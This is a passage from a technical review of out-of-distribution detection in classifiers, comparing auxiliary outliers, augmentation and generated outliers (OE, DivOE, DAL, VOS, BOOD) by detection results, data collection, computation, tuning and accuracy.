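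On CIFAR-100, diverseMix missed 8.51% of outliers, compared with 19.54% for OE. Blending accounts for only part of this difference, because diverseMix also used the energy loss in this experiment. A detector trained with the energy loss but without blending missed 16.30%.

Two other experiments used the OE loss for both methods. One was the ImageNet-200 test. In the other, a sentiment classifier for film reviews used Wikipedia text as its auxiliary data, and diverseMix blended the embeddings of the texts. These are the AUROCs:

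| Test | OE | diverseMix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 86.86 | 86.36 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.51 | 91.35 |
| Film reviews, average of four text sources | 91.57 | 94.02 |

With the loss function held fixed, detection on images improves slightly for far outliers and worsens slightly for near ones. The improvement on text is clearer.

In further tests on CIFAR-100 with the energy loss, blending in proportions that did not depend on the scores lowered the share of missed outliers from 16.30% to 12.56%, and blending in proportions based on the scores lowered it to 8.51%. Pasting a rectangle of one outlier into another brought no clear gain.

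The result depended heavily on the temperature. At T = 1, the share missed was 15.62%, close to the result without blending. At that setting, scores of 12 and 2 would give the bicycle a weight above 0.9999, so the blended image would be an almost unaltered bicycle. The gain therefore requires mixing the images as well as favouring the outliers that score as familiar.

Yao and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater variety among the outliers. But their scoring rule also favours outliers that are hard for the model to reject, so the full method changes both the outliers' variety and their closeness to the known classes.

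### DivOE: extrapolating from the outliers

Zhu and colleagues' own method, DivOE, aims at closeness more directly. In each batch it leaves half of the outliers alone and changes the pixels of the other half in small steps:

new image = current image + step size × sign of the gradient of the outlier loss

The sign shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, making the model more confident that the outlier belongs to some known class. By default, the method takes five steps and keeps every pixel value within 0.05 of its original, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person would still see a bicycle, but the model might now give "dog" a higher probability than the other classes. Training then teaches the model to give the altered bicycle equal probabilities too.

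Compared with OE, DivOE lowered the share of missed outliers from 27.67% to 24.80% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.94% to 60.12% on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the directed changes with other kinds. The table gives the percentage of outliers missed:

| Change to the auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (OE) | 13.76 | 27.67 |
| Half altered to look less familiar to the model | 13.20 | 27.36 |
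| Half altered with random noise | 13.19 | 26.16 |
| Half altered with CutMix | 13.95 | 28.46 |
| Half altered with Mixup | 12.87 | 25.70 |
| Half altered with AugMix | 12.41 | 25.40 |
| Half altered to look more familiar (DivOE) | 11.66 | 24.80 |
| All altered to look more familiar | 22.05 | 43.18 |

AugMix achieved 64% of DivOE's improvement on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100. Even random noise achieved about half of the improvement on CIFAR-100. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on varied versions of the outliers, and the rest comes from moving them towards the known classes.

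The result for random noise seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that noise made auxiliary outliers less useful. They used strong noise (variance 0.1), a different loss and a different auxiliary set, any of which could explain the difference.

The last row of the table shows that moving every outlier closer can harm detection. The harm was greatest on the cropped scenes that also caused trouble for MixOE. In a similar run with every outlier altered, the detector missed 61% of that set, compared with about 5% for OE. A network that trains only on the hardest outliers can become worse at rejecting easy ones. Altering a small share of the outliers was enough, since changing one in ten worked slightly better on CIFAR-100 than changing half.

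DivOE compensates only slightly for a small auxiliary set. With 1,000 auxiliary images, plain OE missed 38.40% of outliers on CIFAR-100 and DivOE missed 36.74%. With 50,000 images, plain OE missed 26.72%, so the improvement from DivOE was only about a seventh of the improvement from adding real images.

DivOE's advantage over OE also depended on the experiment. Yao and colleagues used an auxiliary set of almost 1.3 million images and found DivOE slightly worse on CIFAR-10, where it missed 11.41% of outliers and OE missed 9.66%. On CIFAR-100, DivOE was ahead by 0.6 points, less than the variation between training runs.

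### DAL: altering features instead of pixels

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a theoretical reason for altering outliers. They measure the gap between the auxiliary outliers and those in use by the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. Under certain assumptions, the gap can add up to this amount to the detector's loss in use:

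α × L × W

α is the weight on the outlier loss, and L limits how quickly that loss can change as an input changes. If a detector instead trains on the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the auxiliary one, the term becomes

α × L × max(0, W − ρ)

For example, if W is 8 and ρ is 3, this term depends on a gap of 5 instead of 8. A larger ρ reduces the term further but makes training harder, because the network must do well on a wider range of outliers.

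The method, DAL, alters the network's features for each outlier just before the final classification layer. It starts with a tiny random change and takes ten steps that increase the outlier loss minus a penalty on the size of the change. After each batch, the penalty rises if the average change was larger than a threshold ρ and falls if it was smaller. The network then learns to give the altered features equal class probabilities.

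With 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary source, DAL missed an average of 2.68% of outliers on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.67% for OE. On CIFAR-100, DAL missed 29.68% and OE missed 43.14%. Most of the CIFAR-100 gain came from three of the five test sets. DAL missed 19.35% of house numbers, compared with 46.73% for OE, but it still missed 49.35% of Places scenes, compared with 54.30% for OE.

DAL also helped with harder outliers. When a CIFAR-10 classifier had to reject CIFAR-100 photographs, the share it missed fell from 29.40% to 25.45%. AUROC rose only from 94.20 to 94.34, so the benefit was mostly near that one threshold. DAL trained for 50 passes, five times as many as the original OE fine-tuning, and this may explain part of its gains.

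### VOS: outliers from the known classes alone

MixOE, diverseMix, DivOE and DAL all need a set of real outliers to start from. VOS, which Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs only the labelled training data. It models the features of each known class as a Gaussian distribution and draws artificial outliers from the parts of the distribution where examples are rare. The network then trains on these points as outliers.

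In two dimensions, for example, about 1.1% of a round Gaussian cloud lies more than three standard deviations from its centre. A program could draw 10,000 points from the cloud for "dog" and keep the 110 or so beyond that distance. These would form a thin ring around the points for ordinary dogs.

VOS is more selective than random augmentation because it picks points that are unusual according to its own model of the class, whereas a random crop may still show a normal dog. How well this works depends on the accuracy of that model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that real features may not form Gaussian clusters, especially when there are many classes. An artificial point may also correspond to no possible image, or to a real but uncommon dog.

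Later comparisons were unfavourable to VOS. The table gives the percentage of outliers missed at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The third column is for an ordinary classifier that uses the energy score and has never trained on outliers:

| ID data | Source of scores | Energy score, no outliers | VOS | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Zhu and colleagues | 32.82 | 34.30 | 13.76 |
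| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | 33.21 | 33.57 | 4.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Zhu and colleagues | 71.93 | 70.87 | 27.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 69.84 | 73.80 | 43.14 |
| ImageNet | Zhu and colleagues | 71.44 | 74.00 | 61.94 |

VOS did about as well as the ordinary classifier and much worse than OE. Both sets of results come from researchers testing their own methods, and VOS might do better with more tuning. But the two groups got largely similar results with different auxiliary data.

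One explanation is that VOS has no information from outside the training set. It can mark off the region where known examples are common, but it cannot find the features that distinguish dogs from foxes if the network has not already learned to compute them in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues' spherical model gives a similar reason for doubt, since outliers made only from ID examples reproduce any flaws in those examples.

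### Variety, closeness or outside knowledge

The evidence for using outliers close to the known classes is strongest when those classes are very similar to one another. Ordinary web photographs did not improve detection of unfamiliar birds and aircraft, but blending the same photographs with ID images did. For more general classifiers, moving outliers closer to the known classes helps only in moderation. DivOE's directed changes to outliers worked better than random ones, but altering every outlier was far worse than altering none.

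Variety explains much of the remaining improvement. AugMix achieved most of DivOE's improvement without using the model to choose a direction in which to change the images, and diverseMix lost nearly all of its benefit at the setting where it would hardly blend them. These methods recombine what the auxiliary photographs already show, so they cannot supply everything a larger collection would. This fits the finding that extending 1,000 photographs brought a small gain, while collecting 49,000 more brought a large one.

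The poor results for VOS suggest that placing synthetic outliers carefully cannot make up for a lack of outside information. Diffusion models usually add such information, because they have been trained on many real images outside the developer's own data. Success with them therefore does not show that the labelled training set was sufficient, and generating the images also takes computation.

Generated outliers may help because they are well placed or because the generator was trained on outside data. To separate these effects, researchers could train one detector on generated outliers and another on photographs from the generator's training collection, with the same loss and number of images. They could also use the same placement rule with a generator trained only on the ID data. If its outliers worked equally well, the benefit would come from their placement.

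A developer who has a relevant auxiliary set has good reason to augment part of it and leave the rest unaltered. AugMix is a simple method to start with, and MixOE is worth testing when the known classes are very similar, such as species of bird. A developer with no auxiliary set should not expect artificial features, such as those in VOS, to replace one.

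## What each source costs

Finding and cleaning auxiliary outliers takes more work than transforming training images. Once the images are ready, a training step takes about the same amount of compute with either source. Either way, the developer has to choose settings without knowing which outliers the model will encounter in use.

### Finding the data

Many experiments with small images took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. *80 million tiny images* describes how Torralba, Fergus and Freeman built the collection. They took 75,062 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning, and used a program to search for them on seven image search engines. After eight months they had 97,245,098 images. Removing blank images and duplicates within each word's results left 79,302,017, which they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. The collection filled 760 GB.

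Torralba and colleagues considered it impractical to remove mislabelled pictures from such a large collection. Some photographs of people were labelled with slurs. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane identified offensive categories in the collection and called for their removal. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) credits their investigation with prompting the collection's withdrawal.

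By 1 July 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which hosted the collection, had taken it permanently offline. The official statement, reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), attributes the problem to the automatic use of WordNet nouns. According to the statement, even inspecting every image by hand would not guarantee the removal of all the offensive ones, because people can struggle to recognise such small pictures. It includes a request that researchers stop using the collection and delete their copies. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Zhang and colleagues note are subsets of the same collection, remain standard benchmarks.

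A much smaller set has taken its place. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer 300,000 images from the original collection on *Outlier Exposure*, the code page for their 2018 paper. They removed the CIFAR and scene classes, as well as images with "divisive metadata". The 300,000 web photographs in several experiments described earlier come from this set. PyTorch-OOD's *Outlier Exposure*, a worked example for a software library, also uses it. A filter based on metadata can still miss an offensive picture with a harmless label.

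The cleaned set holds only 0.4% of the original images, but this is rarely a problem, since 50,000 images worked nearly as well as much larger sets in the 2018 experiments. Low resolution is a more serious limit. Hendrycks and colleagues found the tiny images too coarse for classifying larger photographs, so they used ImageNet-22K instead.

English text is easier to find, and its source may matter little. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with Project Gutenberg books for a film-review classifier, the average AUROC rose only from 89.3 to 90.1.

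Outliers are harder to collect for specialised data because a useful outlier has to be abnormal but still the same kind of data as the normal examples. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. A developer can record healthy machines for as long as necessary, but faults are rare, so it is hard to collect a varied set of faulty recordings. They expect a similar shortage for translation from less widely spoken languages.

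The same reasoning applies to factory photographs, because a working production line makes many good parts and few defective ones. Scans of rare medical conditions are also scarce, and hospitals can't freely share patients' records. Web photographs are plentiful, but the factory experiments showed that they do little to help a network learn what a small defect looks like.

Random augmentation avoids the search for outlier data, since developers can transform the images they already have for training the classifier. They still need some idea of what real outliers look like, because a badly matched transformation can make detection worse.

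### Removing known classes and test classes

An auxiliary set should exclude the known classes and, for a fair test, the test and validation outliers too. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues used WordNet to identify and remove 203 of the 800 ImageNet categories from the training outliers. They also removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a set of scenes, and reserved 20 Tiny ImageNet categories for validation.

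Deleting images by category works for ImageNet because every image has a category. Labels in web collections are less reliable. Torralba and colleagues warn that the pictures in their web collection are often unrelated to the search word used to find them, so deleting everything filed under "dog" would leave dogs filed under other words.

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the CIFAR photographs from Tiny Images, so other pictures of the CIFAR classes could remain in the dataset.

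An idealised calculation shows how much damage the leftovers can do. Labelled dogs push the network towards "dog", while unlabelled dogs in the outlier set push it towards equal probabilities. If the network can't tell the two groups apart, its best output is an average, weighted by each group's share of the loss. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes, so that dogs make up 1% of the labelled images, and dogs also make up 1% of the outliers. With λ = 0.5, the leftover dogs carry half as much weight as the labelled ones, and the ideal probability of "dog" is

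(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) / 1.5 = 0.67

With only three classes, dogs make up a third of the labelled images, so the same 1% of leftovers would reduce the ideal probability only to 0.99. The more classes a classifier has, the more carefully its developer needs to clean the outliers.

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang et al., 2025) reports an extreme case with generated outliers. Its method finds training images whose features lie close to the boundary between known classes, pushes those features across the boundary, and uses a diffusion model to turn them into pictures. In one experiment without the push, the detector trained on pictures generated from the features of known classes as if they were outliers. Its AUROC was 7.83, far below chance, compared with 97.42 for the full method.

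Transformed training images add no test classes, but each starts out in a known class, so they need to be checked instead for whether they still look normal. In the 100-class example, if one in ten transformed images still looked normal, the ideal probability for a normal image would fall to about 0.95. If all of them did, as when round bottles photographed from above are rotated, it would fall to 0.67.

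### A stricter separation for time series

Training and test outliers may resemble each other because they come from the same source, as some do in OpenOOD, even after a developer removes the classes they share.

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter protocol. Its benchmark has 158 datasets, sorted by type, such as heart recordings, gestures and sound. Each dataset takes a turn as the ID data, with other datasets of the same type as near-OOD and those of different types as far-OOD. A detector tested on near-OOD data trains with far-OOD data as outliers, and vice versa, so it can't do well merely by memorising features of the test datasets. For example, a heartbeat classifier might train with gestures and sounds as outliers and then be tested on other heart recordings.

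Borrowing outliers from other datasets also takes preparation. The recordings differ in length and number of channels, so the program stretches or shrinks each one to the length of the ID data, then drops surplus channels or repeats existing ones. These operations could leave traces that make outliers easier to recognise, like the faulty resizing in the image test sets discussed earlier.

The protocol also leaves fewer training outliers for the far-OOD test, because only datasets of the same type are available. On the multichannel recordings, training with this smaller set raised the share of far outliers missed from 3.30% to 4.21%. Blending the outliers with ID recordings, as in MixOE, lowered it to 3.03%.

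### Computation

To learn from an image, a network makes a forward pass, which computes its output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as a forward pass. Counting a forward pass as one unit, each image therefore costs about three units, wherever it came from:

| Images in one training step | Forward passes | Backward passes | Approximate work |
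|---|---|---|---|
| 128 labelled | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| 128 labelled, 128 auxiliary outliers | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| 128 labelled, 128 transformed images | 256 | 256 | 768, plus the transformations |
| 128 labelled, 256 auxiliary outliers | 384 | 384 | 1,152 |

Adding a batch of outliers as large as the regular batch doubles the computation in a training step, whether the outliers come from an auxiliary dataset or from augmentation. Augmentation also takes some computation to rotate images or shuffle their patches, but this is small compared with running a large network, and the CPU can often do it while the GPU trains.

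Outliers add more to total training time the longer they are used. Suppose ordinary training passes through CIFAR's 50,000 images 100 times, or 5 million image presentations. Fine-tuning for ten more passes with an equal number of outliers adds 1 million presentations, or 20%. Using outliers from the start adds 5 million and doubles the total. With two outliers per labelled image, fine-tuning adds 30% and training from the start triples the total. These estimates support Hendrycks and colleagues' description of OE as requiring little computation, at least when a developer fine-tunes an existing classifier.

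Selecting outliers can take more compute than training on them. The outlier-mining method of Chen and colleagues ranks 400,000 web images before each pass and trains on 100,000 of them. Ranking takes one forward pass per image, or about 400,000 units. Training takes another 300,000 units for the chosen outliers and 150,000 for the labelled CIFAR images. The total is almost six times the compute of ordinary training, excluding the adversarial changes the method makes to some outliers.

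Some augmentation methods also need a lot of computation. CSI makes two versions of each photograph in each of four orientations, so the network processes eight images where ordinary training processes one. Zhang and colleagues trained their ImageNet models on two graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each, and did not have the resources to run CSI on ImageNet.

CSI also makes each prediction slower. A classifier trained with OE gives its class probabilities and its MSP in a single forward pass. CSI's detection score needs at least four passes, one for each orientation, or 40 if the developer averages over ten random crops. CSI also compares each new image with features stored from the training images. For a system that handles millions of inputs, this extra computation could matter more than the computation needed for training.

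### Storage, collection and generation

Auxiliary images also need storage, though small ones take up little space. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values of one byte each, so the cleaned set of 300,000 images needs about 0.9 GB uncompressed. Transformed images need no permanent storage because a program can make them during training and then discard them.

Gathering Tiny Images took eight months, but a program did most of the work, and later researchers could reuse the images. A company that needs unusual recordings from its own machines has to pay for all of the collection itself, and much of the expense is likely to be staff time.

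Generated outliers replace collection with computation. Liao and colleagues made 100,000 images for a CIFAR-100 classifier, 1,000 per class, using the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. They report these times:

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Learning the features | 0.62 |
| Making the outlier features | 0.1 |
| Generating the images | 7.5 |
| Training the detector | 8.5 |
| Total | 16.72 |

Generation took about 0.27 seconds per image and 45% of the total time. The images filled about 11.7 GB. These figures exclude the training of Stable Diffusion, and the times would differ on other hardware.

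An earlier method that used the same diffusion model took almost exactly as long, 16.66 hours, but missed 40.31% of outliers, compared with 10.67% for BOOD. Placing generated outliers better therefore took almost no extra computation. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may work less well on data very different from the images used to train the diffusion model. Many of the specialised fields where outliers are hardest to collect would have such data.

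### Choosing the settings

If λ is too low, the outliers have little effect, and if it is too high, the classifier may become less accurate. A developer with only labelled ID images can measure the loss of accuracy but not the gain in detection, and so will tend to choose a λ near zero. Measuring the gain requires validation outliers separate from the training and test outliers.

Augmentation needs the same validation data, and the developer must choose the type and strength of the transformation as well as λ. Generated outliers add other settings. In BOOD, these include how many boundary images to select, how large each push is, and how many more pushes to make after an image's features cross the boundary. The best weight on BOOD's outlier loss was 2.5 for CIFAR-100, while the ImageNet experiments used 1.0. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the settings may be difficult to tune.

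The choice of validation outliers also affects the result. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading detectors on different OOD datasets. Performance varied so much with the tuning set that the detectors' ranking could change, so a developer could choose the wrong detector because of an arbitrary choice of validation data.

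Their solution is to hide some of the known classes and treat them as outliers:

1. Choose some of the known classes at random and set them aside.
2. Train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes.
3. Repeat this with other random choices to get several networks, each with its own hidden classes.
4. Search for the detector settings that best separate hidden from remaining classes, on average over all the networks.
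5. Try different numbers of hidden classes, and compare the results on freshly drawn samples.
6. Use the best settings with the original network, which has trained on every class.

For example, a developer can train a network on cats and dogs, check whether a setting helps it detect rabbits as outliers, and, if it does, use that setting for the network trained on all three animals. Leaving out too few classes tests the setting on a narrow range of outliers, but leaving out too many produces networks unlike the original.

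Mondal and colleagues compared hiding classes with tuning on random noise and on training images with tiny adversarial changes. Neither alternative was consistently better than the other. Hiding classes worked better than both for detectors with many settings, but made little difference for those with few.

Hiding classes during training saves data but takes more computation. Training five networks for each of three numbers of hidden classes would add 15 training runs. The method also suits classifiers with many classes, since hiding one class from a cat-and-dog classifier would leave only one.

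Mondal and colleagues designed it for detectors that work on an already trained network, not for choosing λ. A developer could adapt it to OE by fine-tuning every network with each candidate value. Five networks and four values of λ would take 20 fine-tuning runs, and each network's auxiliary set would have to exclude its hidden classes. Otherwise, a network meant to treat rabbits as unknown could learn about them from the outliers. The same procedure could be used to choose an augmentation, but hidden classes are new kinds of object, so testing on them would be little help in finding the transformation that best imitates a scratch or a stain.

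### Classification accuracy

OE had little effect on accuracy in OpenOOD, while CSI reduced it substantially. Zhang and colleagues report these averages over three training runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.06% | 77.25% | 86.37% |
| OE | 94.63% | 76.84% | 85.82% |
| CSI | 91.16% | 61.60% | Not run |
| RotPred | 95.35% | 76.03% | 86.37% |

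On CIFAR-100, OE lowered accuracy by 0.41 percentage points, which is about the size of the variation between its own runs and could be due to chance. CSI lowered it by 15.65 points, which is far too much to be chance. Rotated images don't necessarily damage a classifier, since RotPred also trains on them and lost only 1.22 points on CIFAR-100. CSI improved CIFAR-10 accuracy in its original experiments, so its poor result here may depend on the training setup.

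Auxiliary outliers can lower accuracy with other methods. With the same outliers as OE, MixOE reached 75.13% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and UDG, which groups unlabelled images during training, reached 71.54%. On ImageNet-200, UDG's accuracy was 68.11%, about 18 points below ordinary training.

In the time-series experiments, auxiliary outliers lowered the classification F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 82.53 to 79.14 on single-channel recordings and from 81.74 to 80.73 on multichannel ones. Generated outliers had mixed effects. Compared with ordinary training, BOOD lowered accuracy from 79.04% to 78.03% on CIFAR-100 but raised it slightly, from 87.64% to 87.92%, on 100 ImageNet classes.

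### Why rare classes are more exposed

Average accuracy can hide harm to rare classes. Suppose a long-tailed training set has ten classes, with 50% of the labelled images in the most common class and 0.5% in the rarest, and 2% of the outliers have features that the network can't distinguish from those of the rarest class. Among 1,000 labelled images and 1,000 outliers, 20 such outliers would then outnumber the 5 images of the rarest class.

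As in the earlier OE example, the gradient at each logit is the model's probability minus the target. If the network gives the rare class a probability of 0.40 on all 25 images, the gradients at that class's logit are:

- 5 × (0.40 − 1) = −3 from the rare images
- 20 × 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = +3 from the outliers, with λ = 0.5

The two effects balance when the model gives the rare class a probability of about 0.40 on its own images. If the most common class also had 20 lookalikes, its 500 labelled images would keep its probability at about 0.98. The rare class is still the most probable class for its own images, but a detector might flag them as outliers, and a small error is more likely to change the predicted class.

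Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, for unbalanced data, the outlier target could match the class frequencies instead of being uniform. They did not need this for their own datasets. In the example above, it would make matters worse by lowering the rare class's probability to 0.337 and raising the most common class's to 0.333 on the same images, leaving the two almost tied.

Outliers made from the training images would pose less risk here, because a rare class produces few of them. If all five rare images still looked normal after transformation, and transformed images of other classes did not resemble the rare class, the probability would settle at 0.70. Shin and Chung's batch-normalisation method avoids the competing gradients, and adding web photographs lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points.

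### The five costs side by side

"Measured" marks results that researchers reported, and "reasoned" marks estimates and arguments.

| Cost | Auxiliary outliers | Outlier-making augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Data supply | Eight months to gather Tiny Images, though 50,000 images can be enough (measured); no ready source in many specialised fields (reasoned) | Uses the training data already at hand (reasoned) |
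| Cleaning | 203 of 800 candidate categories removed for CIFAR (measured) | No test classes to remove, but some outputs may still look normal (reasoned) |
| Computation | Twice the work per step with equal batches; about 20% more in total for a short fine-tuning (reasoned) | The same, plus cheap transformations (reasoned); CSI was infeasible on ImageNet for one group (measured) |
| Tuning | Needs validation outliers to choose λ (reasoned) | Needs them to choose λ, the transformation and its strength (reasoned) |
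| Accuracy | 0.41 points lower on CIFAR-100 with OE (measured); greater risk to rare classes (reasoned) | 15.65 points lower on CIFAR-100 with CSI (measured); less risk to rare classes (reasoned) |
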